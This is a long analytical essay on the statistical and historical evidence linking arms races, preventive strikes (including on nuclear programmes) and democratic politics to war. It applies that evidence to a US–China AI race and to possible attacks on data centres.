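Most of Wallace's supporting cases came from the two world wars, which he divided into pairs of states. He even counted the Soviet attack on Japan in 1945, when the Second World War was nearly over, as a separate case. Suppose ten disputes follow an arms race and one of them grows into a war in which two allies fight three other states. The share of disputes that became wars is 1 in 10, but it rises to 6 in 15 if each of the six pairs of enemies is counted separately. The pairs are also not independent evidence, because some states fought mainly to support an ally.

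This probably explains much of Wallace's 82 percent, but not the whole link. Sample removed the contested world-war pairs, and her results barely changed.

The results also depend on the period over which a researcher looks for a race. In a 1987 study summarised on the blog Monotonous Menagerie (2011), Horn found that more than half of long arms races ended in war. When he used a six-year window instead, he found no significant relationship between arms races and war. Horn thought the longer measure identified states in a lasting conflict, while the shorter one also included brief quarrels. If he was right, a long race may be partly a sign of hostility, and the hostility may be causing the wars.

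Researchers also have to decide how long after a dispute a war still counts as escalation. Sample found that in many of the disputes that Wallace and Diehl had both classified as arms races without escalation, the countries went to war with each other within five years. Unless states that were not racing went to war less often over the same five years, this finding does not strengthen the case that arms races make war more likely.

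A more basic problem is that all these studies look only at states that had a dispute. If arms races deter states from starting disputes, the data omit the cases where deterrence worked. Suppose 100 pairs of states are racing and 100 are not. Among the racing pairs, 10 have a dispute and 3 of those become wars. Among the others, 50 have a dispute and 5 become wars. The racing pairs fought fewer wars, but a researcher who looked only at disputes would conclude that races are dangerous, because 30 percent of disputes became wars after a race and 10 percent did otherwise.

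In *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) identified arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute occurred, so they could test whether racing prevented disputes. They found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. They reached the same conclusion with a statistical model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes. This seems to be the best evidence against the view that arms races keep the peace, because the data include years without disputes, when deterrence could have been working.

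### Major powers after 1945

Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the analysis to all militarized disputes, including those between minor states. Mutual build-ups made war more likely between two major powers or two minor ones, but not between a major and a minor power. Territorial disputes were much more likely to escalate than other disputes in almost all circumstances. However, she found no pattern of escalation among major powers after the Second World War.

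That is the period and the type of state that matter most for the United States and China. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, but the data don't show that arms races between nuclear powers are safe. Major powers have fought each other so rarely since 1945 that a pattern would be hard to detect even if there was one. Suppose nuclear weapons cut the chance that a dispute between major powers becomes a war to 1 percent without an arms race and 3 percent with one. Arms races would still triple the risk, yet there would be a 54 percent chance that none of 20 disputes between racing powers led to war.

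No proxy war in the Cold War escalated to a war between the great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes this to successful, and sometimes barely successful, management of a risk that was always high. That management depended partly on leaders having hours to make decisions. If AI shortens that time, the absence of great-power war since 1945 is a less reliable guide to the future.

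### Military spending without a race

The most recent large study, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro 2025), is more reassuring about armaments in general. This working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, combined spending data for 161 countries with a record of armed conflicts since 1948 that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. Countries that raised their military spending were no more likely to be in a conflict over the next two to three years, and slightly less likely to be in one ten years later. A 12 percent increase in spending, the average size of a yearly change, went with a 2 percent fall in the likelihood of conflict after ten years. That would lower the share of years in which countries were in conflict from 26 percent to about 25.5 percent.

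Most of these conflicts were civil wars. Benmelech and Monteiro found no discernible effect when they looked at conflicts between states separately. They also found no significant effect of two countries' combined military spending on direct conflict between them. They found a lower risk only when they included indirect conflict, such as one country supporting the other's enemies. An 11 percent rise in combined spending was then associated with a 5.3 percent lower risk ten years later, but this estimate is based on only 61 conflicts.

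Higher spending also made wars deadlier. The same 12 percent increase was associated with 1.8 percent more battle deaths a year. In Fearon's bargaining model, costlier wars should be easier to avoid, but Benmelech and Monteiro found that the higher cost did little to prevent them. They suggest that conflicts persist, since the best predictor of a conflict this year is a conflict last year.

They argue that their estimates probably make military spending look more dangerous than it is, because countries arm when they expect a war. This is reasonable, but other biases could work in the opposite direction. For example, growing economies tend to spend more on defence and have fewer civil wars. The study also does not isolate arms races. If two countries have equal budgets, their joint spending rises by 10 percent whether both increase spending by 10 percent or one increases it by 20 percent and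 the other does nothing. The study therefore doesn't contradict Gibler and his colleagues, since ordinary increases in military spending may be fairly harmless even if competitive build-ups between rivals are not.

### Cause, preparation or rivalry

Arms races and war could be linked because races cause wars, because states that expect a war arm for it, or because a deeper rivalry produces both. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) called for tests that would show whether the link is direct, indirect or spurious in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, a reply to Sample. Nobody has fully separated these explanations since.

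The main theory in which arms races help to cause wars is the steps-to-war explanation, which Paul Senese and John Vasquez set out in a 2008 book. In this account, the path to war usually begins with a dispute over territory, because such disputes are harder to settle than others. Leaders then follow the standard advice of power politics and show strength by forming alliances and building up arms. Each step makes the other side feel more threatened and gives hardliners more influence, which makes compromise harder in the next dispute. Sample's *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (1998) proposes a similar mechanism, in which a widespread belief in power politics changes how leaders of arming countries perceive a dispute and how they respond to it.

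The dispute over Taiwan fits this theory well. It is territorial, even though the United States doesn't claim the island, and both sides are arming with it in mind. The theory implies that an AI race between the United States and China is more dangerous than the same race between two countries that disagreed only about trade.

An arms race can come before a war without causing it. Ethiopia and Eritrea arguably began a mutual build-up in 1996, two years before they went to war over their border. A dataset would count this as an arms race that led to war, but the two governments may have been preparing for a war they already expected. In that case the build-up was a useful warning, as Wallace suggested, but an agreement to stop it might not have prevented the war.

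Researchers cannot tell from spending figures whether two states are in an arms race or just happen to be arming at the same time, because the difference lies in the states' motives. Ioannis Nioutsikos, who studies the rivalry between Greece and Turkey, argues that research on arms races and disputes has reached a stalemate because motives are so hard to capture.

Rivalry alone could produce the whole statistical link between arms races and war. In a hypothetical set of 400 disputes, 100 are between bitter rivals and 300 are between states with milder quarrels.

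- The bitter rivals were racing before 60 percent of their disputes, and 30 percent of their disputes become wars whether or not they were racing.
- The other states were racing before 10 percent of their disputes, and 5 percent of their disputes become wars, again whether or not they were racing.

In the example, war would follow about 22 percent of the disputes with an arms race and 8 percent of the others, even though racing has no effect. The newer data on strategic rivals show almost exactly the same gap.

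Gibler and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing rivals only with other rivals, but some rivalries are much more bitter than others, and whatever makes a rivalry bitter may also start the race. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* treats races as a product of uncertainty and finds that they are most likely where states compete over something important. In the bargaining models, uncertainty about a rival's strength and a stake worth fighting for also make war more likely, so these two factors could cause both the race and the war.

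Together, these studies make it hard to argue that arms races generally prevent war. They give much less reason to believe that ending a race would cut the risk of war to a third of its level, because some of the threefold difference in Sample's data probably comes from the hostility that made states race.

### Races that a state's situation justifies

Glaser argues that arming is sometimes a state's best choice, which suggests that some arms races may affect the likelihood of war differently from others. If a state arms for good reason and then has to fight, its dangerous situation may have caused both the race and the war. But when a state arms without good reason, the race itself can create the danger.

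Suppose a state with an aggressive neighbour has a 15 percent chance of war if it does nothing and a 10 percent chance if it arms. It arms, and the neighbour does too. States in calmer regions do not arm, and their chance of war is 2 percent. In a dataset, war would be five times as common among the states that raced, even though arming had reduced their risk by a third. Suppose instead that a state in a calm region arms and alarms its neighbour, and the resulting race triples the chance of war from 2 to 6 percent.

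Glaser thinks that many past arms races were unjustified, and that they wasted money, damaged relations and made war more likely. Spending data alone can't confirm this, because it also depends on a judgment about what would have happened if the state had not armed. People who disagree about AI often disagree about this same judgment. Those who believe that AI will make existing forces obsolete see American investment as a justified response. Rendall and colleagues, who find little sign that China is racing to superintelligence, have more reason to think that an American race would create a problem.

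### Applying the statistics to AI

These studies rely mainly on military spending, so their data would exclude the private, civilian investment that makes up much of AI spending. Even military AI would barely affect the totals. If AI takes up 1 percent of a defence budget, as Scharre estimated for the United States, and spending on it doubles in a year, that adds only 1 percent to the total budget. This is far below the 10 percent annual growth that Wallace associated with arms races. The increase in the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would show up clearly in such data, but new money for autonomous warfare accounts for only about an eighth of it.

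Whether the findings apply to private investment depends on how governments react to it, because the steps-to-war mechanism works through fear and the influence of hardliners. An American company's data centre could have much the same effect as a new warship if Chinese leaders regard it as a source of military power, but the history of arms races is of little relevance if they regard it as ordinary business.

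The AI race also differs from most past arms races because it is mainly about quality rather than quantity. Huntington argued that races to build more of the same weapons are more likely to end in war than races to develop better ones, partly because each new technology gives the state that is behind another chance to catch up. This is mildly reassuring about AI as long as leads remain temporary, but not if the first state to reach superintelligence gains a decisive advantage, since its rival would then be unable to catch up.

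An average over two centuries is a poor estimate for a single pair of states. Kempkey and colleagues recommend judging the risk of escalation for particular pairs or small groups of countries. They also describe how war could lead to an AI race. Smaller wars let states test AI-enabled weapons, and the results encourage other militaries to acquire them. A future study that found AI races and wars occurring together would have to rule out this explanation.

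An equivalent test for AI would need:

- a yearly measure of each state's military AI, such as the computing power available to its armed forces and the number of AI-enabled weapons in service;
- evidence that each state was responding to the other, which researchers would have to code without knowing whether a dispute followed;
- a separate measure of how hostile the two states were before the race began;
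- changes in AI capability that had nothing to do with an expected war, such as a commercial breakthrough or an accidental chip shortage;
- enough disputes, with and without an AI race, to compare.

The number of disputes is probably the hardest requirement to meet. Sample found that 26 percent of disputes became wars after an arms race, compared with 8 percent otherwise. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap that large, a study would need about 70 disputes that followed a race and 70 that did not. If the rates were 3 percent and 1 percent, as in the example of nuclear powers, it would need about 770 of each. The United States and China will not have that many disputes in any useful period. Researchers could study smaller rivals such as India and Pakistan, or measure the start of militarized disputes instead of war. Either would provide more cases, but for some time those cases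 would mostly involve drones and targeting software, and researchers would learn little from them about a race to superintelligence.

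## Historical cases of striking or sparing a rising rival

Records of individual decisions sometimes show what leaders feared and which options they turned down, which counts of disputes can't. Several times since 1914, a government has expected a rival to become much more dangerous and has had to choose between attacking soon and accepting the greater danger. Historians know most about decisions that led to famous wars or whose records governments later declassified, and very little about the rising states that nobody considered attacking. The well-documented cases are therefore better for learning how leaders make this choice than for estimating how often they choose war.

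### Germany and Russia in 1914

In 1914 Russia adopted a rearmament plan, the Great Programme, which would have added more than 400,000 men to its peacetime army by 1917. It was also using French loans to build railways towards the German border. Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, so faster Russian trains threatened the plan. In the spring of 1914 the chief of the German general staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told the foreign secretary that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and that he did not know how Germany would cope after that. By the foreign secretary's later account, Moltke wanted the government to bring about a war while Germany could still win it.

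Germany could easily see the Russian build-up but could not stop it with a limited attack. German leaders knew that stopping it would require defeating Russia in a general war, which France would almost certainly join. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, hoped that Russia would stand aside while Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, but he accepted the risk of a European war. The war that followed lasted four years, killed about 10 million people and brought down the German monarchy.

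This looks like a textbook commitment problem, since Russia could not credibly promise not to use its future strength. But historians dispute Germany's motives. In the 1960s Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders wanted a war to gain power in Europe and beyond. Others think fear of decline drove them, or that they took a calculated risk and lost. Christopher Clark's 2012 book *The Sleepwalkers* spreads responsibility across several governments. Moltke's warnings can't settle the question, because a general who wants war for any reason has a motive to say that waiting will make his country's position worse. He had already called for war "the sooner the better" in 1912. Nor can anyone know whether the fear was justified, because the war itself largely caused the Russian state's collapse in 1917, the year the programme was due to finish.

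### American decisions on the Soviet and Chinese bombs

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. Some American officers, officials and academics wanted to attack the Soviet Union during this period, before it could build a large arsenal. Calls for preventive strikes continued into the 1950s, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, a survey of attacks and near-attacks on nuclear facilities. Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly ruled out preventive war in June 1950, and the Eisenhower administration rejected it as policy in 1954.

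Washington knew little about the Soviet bomb program. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb was mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Washington also doubted that an attack would work. A 1949 military study, the Harmon report, concluded that atomic strikes on 70 Soviet cities would not by themselves make the Soviet Union surrender, and the Soviet army would still have been able to overrun much of Western Europe.

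Burdette and Demelash judged that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The American decision not to attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly is a counterexample, although perhaps a weak one. The monopoly did not give the United States a decisive advantage, because it had few bombs and the Soviet Union could retaliate without nuclear weapons.

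President Kennedy came closer to attacking China. He and his advisers considered bombing its nuclear programme or sending in covert paramilitary forces, and discussed preventive action with Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001), which publishes declassified documents. Fuhrmann adds that the options included small nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy also had his envoy Averell Harriman raise the Chinese programme with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who showed no interest in acting against it. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy meant to propose a joint attack.

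Meanwhile, State Department analysts argued that a Chinese bomb would change less than the White House feared. In one study, described in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), they expected border wars and support for revolutionaries to continue. They predicted that even intercontinental missiles would not remove America's basic advantage, and recommended relying on deterrence. In a study of October 1963, State Department analysts saw the bomb's direct military value to China as deterring attacks on its territory, according to the National Security Archive.

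In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack the country without provocation. China tested one the next month. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, so a strike on the suspected plutonium reactor would have missed the plant that enriched the uranium. Deterrence has since held between the two countries, which suggests that Kennedy overestimated the danger. He may still have been right to worry in 1963, since he could not know how cautiously China would behave.

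### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was supplying to Iraq. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs and caused another Holocaust. Begin's government had first tried to delay the Iraqi programme through diplomatic pressure, according to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, a thesis on the raid.

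Osirak was a much easier target than the Russian army or the Soviet nuclear programme. It was a single above-ground building at a known location, and Israel regarded it as the centrepiece of Iraq's nuclear programme. Retaliation also looked bearable, because Iraq was already at war with Iran, had no nuclear weapons and did not border Israel. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Iraq did not go to war in response.

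The effect of Israel's raid on the Iraqi nuclear programme is much less clear. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it substantially delayed an Iraqi bomb, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak*, draws on newer Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route, but a decade later the country was close to being able to build a bomb. On this account, the raid increased the long-term danger even though it destroyed the reactor.

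The American-led coalition bombed Iraq's nuclear facilities again in the Gulf War of 1991. Some escaped damage, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's programme was much harder to destroy than Iraq's. Around 2012, Fuhrmann listed half a dozen facilities that an attacker would probably have to hit, and thought the chance of success was much lower than against a state with a single vital plant. For years the United States and Israel relied on milder measures, including the Stuxnet malware and Israel's assassinations of scientists. These measures neither caused a war nor removed the perceived threat, and the two governments eventually turned to bombing. Delaney's ladder of attacks on AI, from cyberattacks up to missile strikes, implies a similar danger of escalation.

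Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build one within months or a year. US intelligence agencies had said publicly in March that Iran was not building a weapon, but US bombers joined the attack on 22 June. Israel had reason to expect less retaliation than in earlier years, because in 2024 it had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iranian air defences. That December, *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* (Messmer, 2024) granted that Israel might have the upper hand but used Osirak as a warning about miscalculation. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and the fighting stopped after 12 days.

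The bombing wrecked known facilities but left outsiders knowing less about the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new underground enrichment plant at Isfahan, and IAEA inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the attack began, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, a Romanian report based on Reuters. Iran has not let them in since. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). It also could not account for more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to near weapons grade. That may be enough for up to ten bombs after further processing, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

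The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, eight months after the first campaign. President Trump had said days earlier that Iran had restarted its nuclear programme and was developing missiles that could reach the United States. US intelligence, however, thought such missiles would take until 2035. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against American allies across the region and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, causing a worldwide fuel crisis. After several failed ceasefires, the war was still going on in late November. It had killed thousands of people and, by the Pentagon's estimate, cost the United States $48.3 billion.

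The 2026 attack is a poor test of preventive war theory, because the United States also wanted to change the Iranian government and gave other reasons for fighting. But it shows that an attack that only delays a programme can leave the attacker facing the same choice soon afterwards. It also suggests that the response to a second strike may be harder to bear than the response to the first, particularly when the attacker starts to threaten the regime itself.

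### New technology and the hope of a quick victory

A state may also attack because it thinks a new technology will make the war short. In Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon argues that wars often begin when the aggressor believes it can win quickly and fairly easily, and that new technology often encourages this belief. For example, he thinks Germany's railways and industry made its leaders overconfident in 1914 that they could defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. He worries that AI could seem to offer a way to kill or isolate an enemy's leaders at once.

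The German record supports only part of this. The war plan did depend on railways and speed, but Moltke had warned the Kaiser years earlier that a war with France would be long and exhausting. Germany needed a quick victory because it feared a long war on two fronts, but that doesn't show it was confident of one. Russia's own railway building added to the fear. A technology that both sides are acquiring can therefore push a state towards war by making delay look dangerous, even if its generals doubt they will win easily.

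O'Hanlon's other examples include the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the US invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He chose them because the attackers were wrong, so they can't show how often new technology leads to war. A fair test would also include states that gained a technological lead and didn't attack, such as the United States in the late 1940s, and states that attacked and won quickly, such as Israel in 1967. O'Hanlon himself attributes Russia's overconfidence in Ukraine to the easy seizure of Crimea in 2014, not to a new weapon.

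His narrower warning, that early technical success does not make a war short, holds up better. In 2026, American and Israeli forces killed Iran's supreme leader in their opening strikes. The American forces used AI to help find targets, but Iran was still fighting nine months later.

### What predicts an attack on a nuclear programme

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tested these decisions statistically, using the few cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a state without nuclear weapons. By Fuhrmann's count, states have attacked such facilities more than a dozen times since 1941, mostly during ongoing wars, and seriously considered several other attacks.

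Three things made a state more likely to attack or consider it:

- it had fought the other state before;
- the other state was highly autocratic;
- the two had very different foreign policy interests.

According to a record of the replication, Fuhrmann and Kreps estimated a coefficient of 2.845 for earlier violent conflict, and another team reproduced it from the original data and code. Its standard error is 1.006, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. The effect is clearly positive, but its size is very uncertain.

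In a 2009 version of the study, Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor international condemnation deters states from attacking, and that states accept serious consequences if the threat seems great enough. For example, in 2007, after the study period, Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a Syrian reactor. Bush thought the mission would be easy, but decided that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel, which had fought Syria several times and was much closer to it, then bombed the reactor itself.

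Other decisions suggest that the expected consequences of an attack do matter. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann says that India held back partly for fear of condemnation, and that the United States spared Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because it expected the military consequences to be too severe. He acknowledges, however, that many such practical considerations were not statistically significant. With so few attacks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. States may also consider an attack because the threat is great and then reject it because of the likely consequences, in which case a study of when states consider attacks would mostly detect the effect of the threat.

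On these predictors, an American attack on a Chinese AI programme looks more likely than the reverse, because only China is an autocracy. The other predictors apply equally to both countries, which fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953 and often have divergent interests. However, the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it provides no evidence of how either country would treat a nuclear-armed one.

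### From nuclear sites to data centres

Leaders who fear a rival's AI would face the same questions as Begin or Kennedy, but with less information. Inspectors can weigh uranium and calculate roughly how many bombs it would make. AI has no equivalent unit and no agreed red line. This vagueness could lead governments to delay an attack, but it may instead leave the timing to the most fearful leader. Attackers have not needed a clear threshold in the past. According to Fuhrmann, neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 was on the verge of building nuclear weapons when Israel struck.

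The largest data centres are as easy to find as Osirak was, because they are huge and use as much electricity as a city. But even Iran's handful of main nuclear sites was too many for two bombing campaigns to end its programme, and Mazarr counts hundreds of AI-related sites in each of the United States and China. Hitting only the few sites that can train frontier models might slow the next model but would not remove existing ones.

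The clearest flaw in the nuclear analogy is that a trained AI model, unlike uranium, can be copied. If Iran had divided 400 kilograms of uranium equally among ten sites and an attacker destroyed nine, it would have 40 kilograms left, enough for perhaps one bomb. A state that kept copies of a model at ten sites and lost nine would still have the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. The owner would still need chips to run it, so bombing data centres would limit how much work the model could do. But an attacker has a much stronger reason to strike before training finishes than afterwards, and outsiders may not know which training run matters. Israel faced a simpler version of this problem, and bombed both Osirak and the Syrian reactor before they began operating.

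The other major difference is that both the United States and China have nuclear weapons, while Iraq, Syria and Iran did not when Israel attacked them. The closest precedent is the border crisis of 1969, when the Soviet Union seriously considered striking the nuclear facilities of China, which by then had a small arsenal, but did not attack. One decision is weak evidence, but the United States also refrained from attacking the Soviet Union in the 1950s. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but it was already at war with the American-led coalition, and the missiles missed.

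The analogy holds better for how inspection and attack affect trust. Osirak was under IAEA safeguards, and France supplied it only for peaceful use, but Israel still believed that Iraq meant to make bombs with it. A state may be just as doubtful of a rival's assurances that a data centre is civilian. Bombing can also destroy whatever openness exists, as it did in Iran. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that strikes can push a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. After an attack on its data centres, a state would have good reason to train its models in secret and stop sharing its testing methods.

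If most of AI's military value comes from its gradual spread through an economy and its armed forces, Germany's decision to go to war in 1914 may be a better guide than Israel's strike on Osirak. Germany could see Russia growing stronger but had no single target it could destroy to stop this, so its only military option was a general war. The United States or China would also risk nuclear retaliation in a general war, which gives each a far stronger reason to wait than Germany had. That risk would deter leaders much less if they came to believe, as Moltke did, that war was coming anyway.

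## Evidence on democracies, rally effects and war

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, and Prime Minister Menachem Begin's party won an election on 30 June by a single seat. His opponents accused him of timing the raid to win votes. Begin feared that a Labor government would not attack if it took office. The election may therefore have made the raid more likely, although people often expect democracy to make leaders more careful about war.

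### What voters can do to a leader

Voters fund wars through their taxes and sometimes die in them, so a leader who needs their votes has reason to avoid a war that would be long, deadly, expensive or lost. But elections can also push leaders towards war. In a crisis, voters may rally behind the leader, at least briefly. They may also punish a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost, an idea that Fearon developed in a 1994 article. Audience costs can prevent a war, because a rival is more likely to believe a threat that a leader would be punished for abandoning. But they also make it harder for the leader to retreat if the rival doesn't give in.

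In 2007, Michael Tomz described hypothetical crises to Americans and found that they approved less of a president who threatened force and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues repeated this and three other well-known experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and found much the same patterns (*The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, 2024). But Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that presidents lose much less support for backing down if they say that new information changed their minds. A revised estimate of a rival's AI capabilities would be an easy excuse, since few voters could check it.

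Politicians seem to care what voters think about using military force. In *Public Opinion and Decisions about Military Force in Democracies*, Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo presented members of the Israeli parliament with a hypothetical crisis and varied the information about public opinion. The members were more willing to use force when told that the public favoured it.

### Leaders who gain more from war than their countries

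In Fearon's basic model, each state acts like a single person. Jackson and Morelli, in *Political Bias and War*, drop this assumption and look at whoever decides whether to go to war, such as a president, a monarch or the median voter. They define political bias as this person's share of the gains from war divided by their share of what the country has at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs war as the country would. A general who would gain power from a victory has a bias above 1, while a president who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

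Suppose two countries each have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. War destroys 10 of each country's wealth, and the loser also gives up 40 to the winner. On average, each country gains 20 from fighting (half of 40) and loses 30 (the 10 destroyed plus half of 40). Neither country can expect to benefit from war, but a leader with a bias above 1.5 can, because that leader counts the gain of 20 as more than 30.

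- If one leader has a bias of 3 and the other a bias of 1, they can still make a deal. The unbiased leader expects war to cost 10 overall, so will pay up to 10 to avoid it, and 10 is just enough to satisfy the biased leader.
- If the biased leader has a bias of 4, only a payment of 12.5 or more would do. The unbiased leader won't pay that much, so there is a war.
- If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want war and neither will pay for peace.

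These wars happen even though both sides know the odds and both countries would be better off with a settlement. But two unbiased leaders never fight if they can make payments and keep their promises. Jackson and Morelli call this "unbiased peace" and suggest that it helps explain why democracies rarely fight each other, if democratic leaders tend to be less biased. They don't measure anyone's bias, so this is only a possible explanation.

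*No Kin In The Game* provides more direct evidence by comparing members of the US Congress who had sons of draft age with members who had daughters of the same age during the conscription-era wars of the twentieth century. Those with sons were less likely to vote for conscription, and their support recovered once their sons were too old for the draft. This suggests that elected politicians treat war differently when their own children might have to fight, although these votes were about conscription, not whether to start a war.

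Voters may also have good reason to choose a biased leader. In the example, a country whose leader has a bias of 3 collects 10 from an unbiased rival without fighting. But voters who choose such a leader are betting that the rival won't do the same and that the stakes won't rise. If the loser had to give up 60 instead of 40, the most biased leader an unbiased rival could still buy off would have a bias of 2 instead of 3. If AI raised the stakes in this way, a leader who had been a good choice before could lead the country into war.

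It is harder to secure peace through a transfer if the transfer makes the recipient stronger and the recipient can't commit to peace. In another example from Jackson and Morelli, a transfer of 8 prevents war because it hardly changes the recipient's chance of winning, while a transfer of 10 raises that chance to 75 percent and leads to war. Advanced AI chips would be a risky concession for this reason.

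### How large rallies are

Mueller (1970) named the rally effect in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson*, which used about 300 Gallup polls to explain why presidents' approval rose and fell. He expected approval to decline over a term, with sudden international crises causing short-lived increases. A long war, however, could lower approval, and Mueller quotes Lyndon Johnson's estimate that Vietnam had lowered his poll rating by 20 points.

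Mueller also counted the start of each presidential term as a rally. Samuel Kernell later excluded these and assumed that the effect of each crisis faded to nothing over five months. With these changes, the correlation between rallies and popularity turned negative under Truman, Eisenhower and Johnson, according to adambrown.info's reading notes, *Kernell*. Some of the original rally effect was probably the goodwill that new presidents enjoy.

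In *Presidents, the Use of Military Force, and Public Opinion*, Lian and Oneal (1993) measured the change in the president's approval after all 102 major US uses of force from 1950 to 1984. The average change was zero, even among members of the president's own party. Well-publicised uses of force during a crisis raised approval by only 2 to 3 points. Rallies were larger when the president was already unpopular, when both parties supported him, and when the country was not already at war or tired of war.

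The famous rallies are much bigger than this. The figures for Pearl Harbor and the attacks of 11 September 2001 come from Baum's *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon*. The figure for the Gulf War comes from RealClearPolling's *How Trump’s Approval Stacks Up Against Modern Wartime Presidents* (2026), and those for the Tehran embassy and the Iran war come from Ramsay and Gallagher's *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag* (2026).

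| Event | Change in the president's approval |
|---|---|
| Attack on Pearl Harbor, 1941 | +12 points |
| Seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, 1979 | +26 points |
| First days of the Gulf War, 1991 | +18 points |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | +35 points |
| 102 US uses of force, 1950–1984 | 0 on average |
| First weeks of the Iran war, 2026 | −2 points |

Even a large rally may not last until the next election. George H. W. Bush's approval rating reached 89 percent just after the Gulf War ceasefire, but he lost reelection 20 months later.

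Baum argues that rallies come mainly from people who disapprove of the president only weakly, most of whom support the other party or neither. An unpopular president has more of these people to win over, which suggests that the leaders who most need support could gain the most from a crisis. But a president whose approval rises from 30 to 40 percent is still unpopular. The review article *The Rally Round the Flag Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force* concludes that only the most spectacular crises, such as full-scale war, produce much of a rally. It also finds the evidence inconclusive on whether American presidents start conflicts to distract voters.

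Evidence from other countries gives leaders even less reason to expect a gain from a crisis. Seo and Horiuchi (2022), in *Natural Experiments of the Rally 'Round the Flag Effects Using Worldwide Surveys*, examined 46 militarized disputes in 27 countries, using 34,118 survey responses, and found that on average the disputes lowered approval of national leaders. Natural experiments of this kind usually compare people whom pollsters happened to interview just before an event with people they interviewed just after it, which gives better evidence of cause and effect than comparing monthly polls. However, most militarized disputes are far smaller than a war between the United States and China would be.

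Three of the four large rallies in the table followed an attack on Americans. The fourth came with the Gulf War, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Godefroidt reviewed about 325 studies in *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes* and found that terrorism is associated with small but significant rallies. Rallies may therefore matter more for how a democracy responds to an attack than for whether it attacks first. An American president who bombed a Chinese data centre could not count on a large rally. But if China sabotaged American data centres, voters might well rally behind a president who promised to retaliate. Such a rally would undermine the hope behind MAIM that the United States would back down.

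### The missing rally over Iran

The war with Iran is the most recent large test. In their review of polls from March and April 2026, Ramsay and Gallagher found the highest support in a Fox News poll from the first few days, which had Americans evenly split on the military action. After the first week, most polls put support between 30 and 39 percent. By late July it had fallen to 30 percent in a Quinnipiac poll, with 60 percent opposed.

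Trump's average approval fell from 41 percent just before the war to 39 percent by 7 April. RealClearPolling's average, which uses different polls, fell from 43.5 to about 40.9 percent. Ramsay and Gallagher warn that these changes don't isolate the effect of the war, because tariffs and immigration enforcement were also unpopular. A rally like the one in 1991 would still be easy to see. Morris (2026) points out that only a handful of conflicts since the Second World War have clearly raised a president's approval, so the lack of a rally over Iran looks typical.

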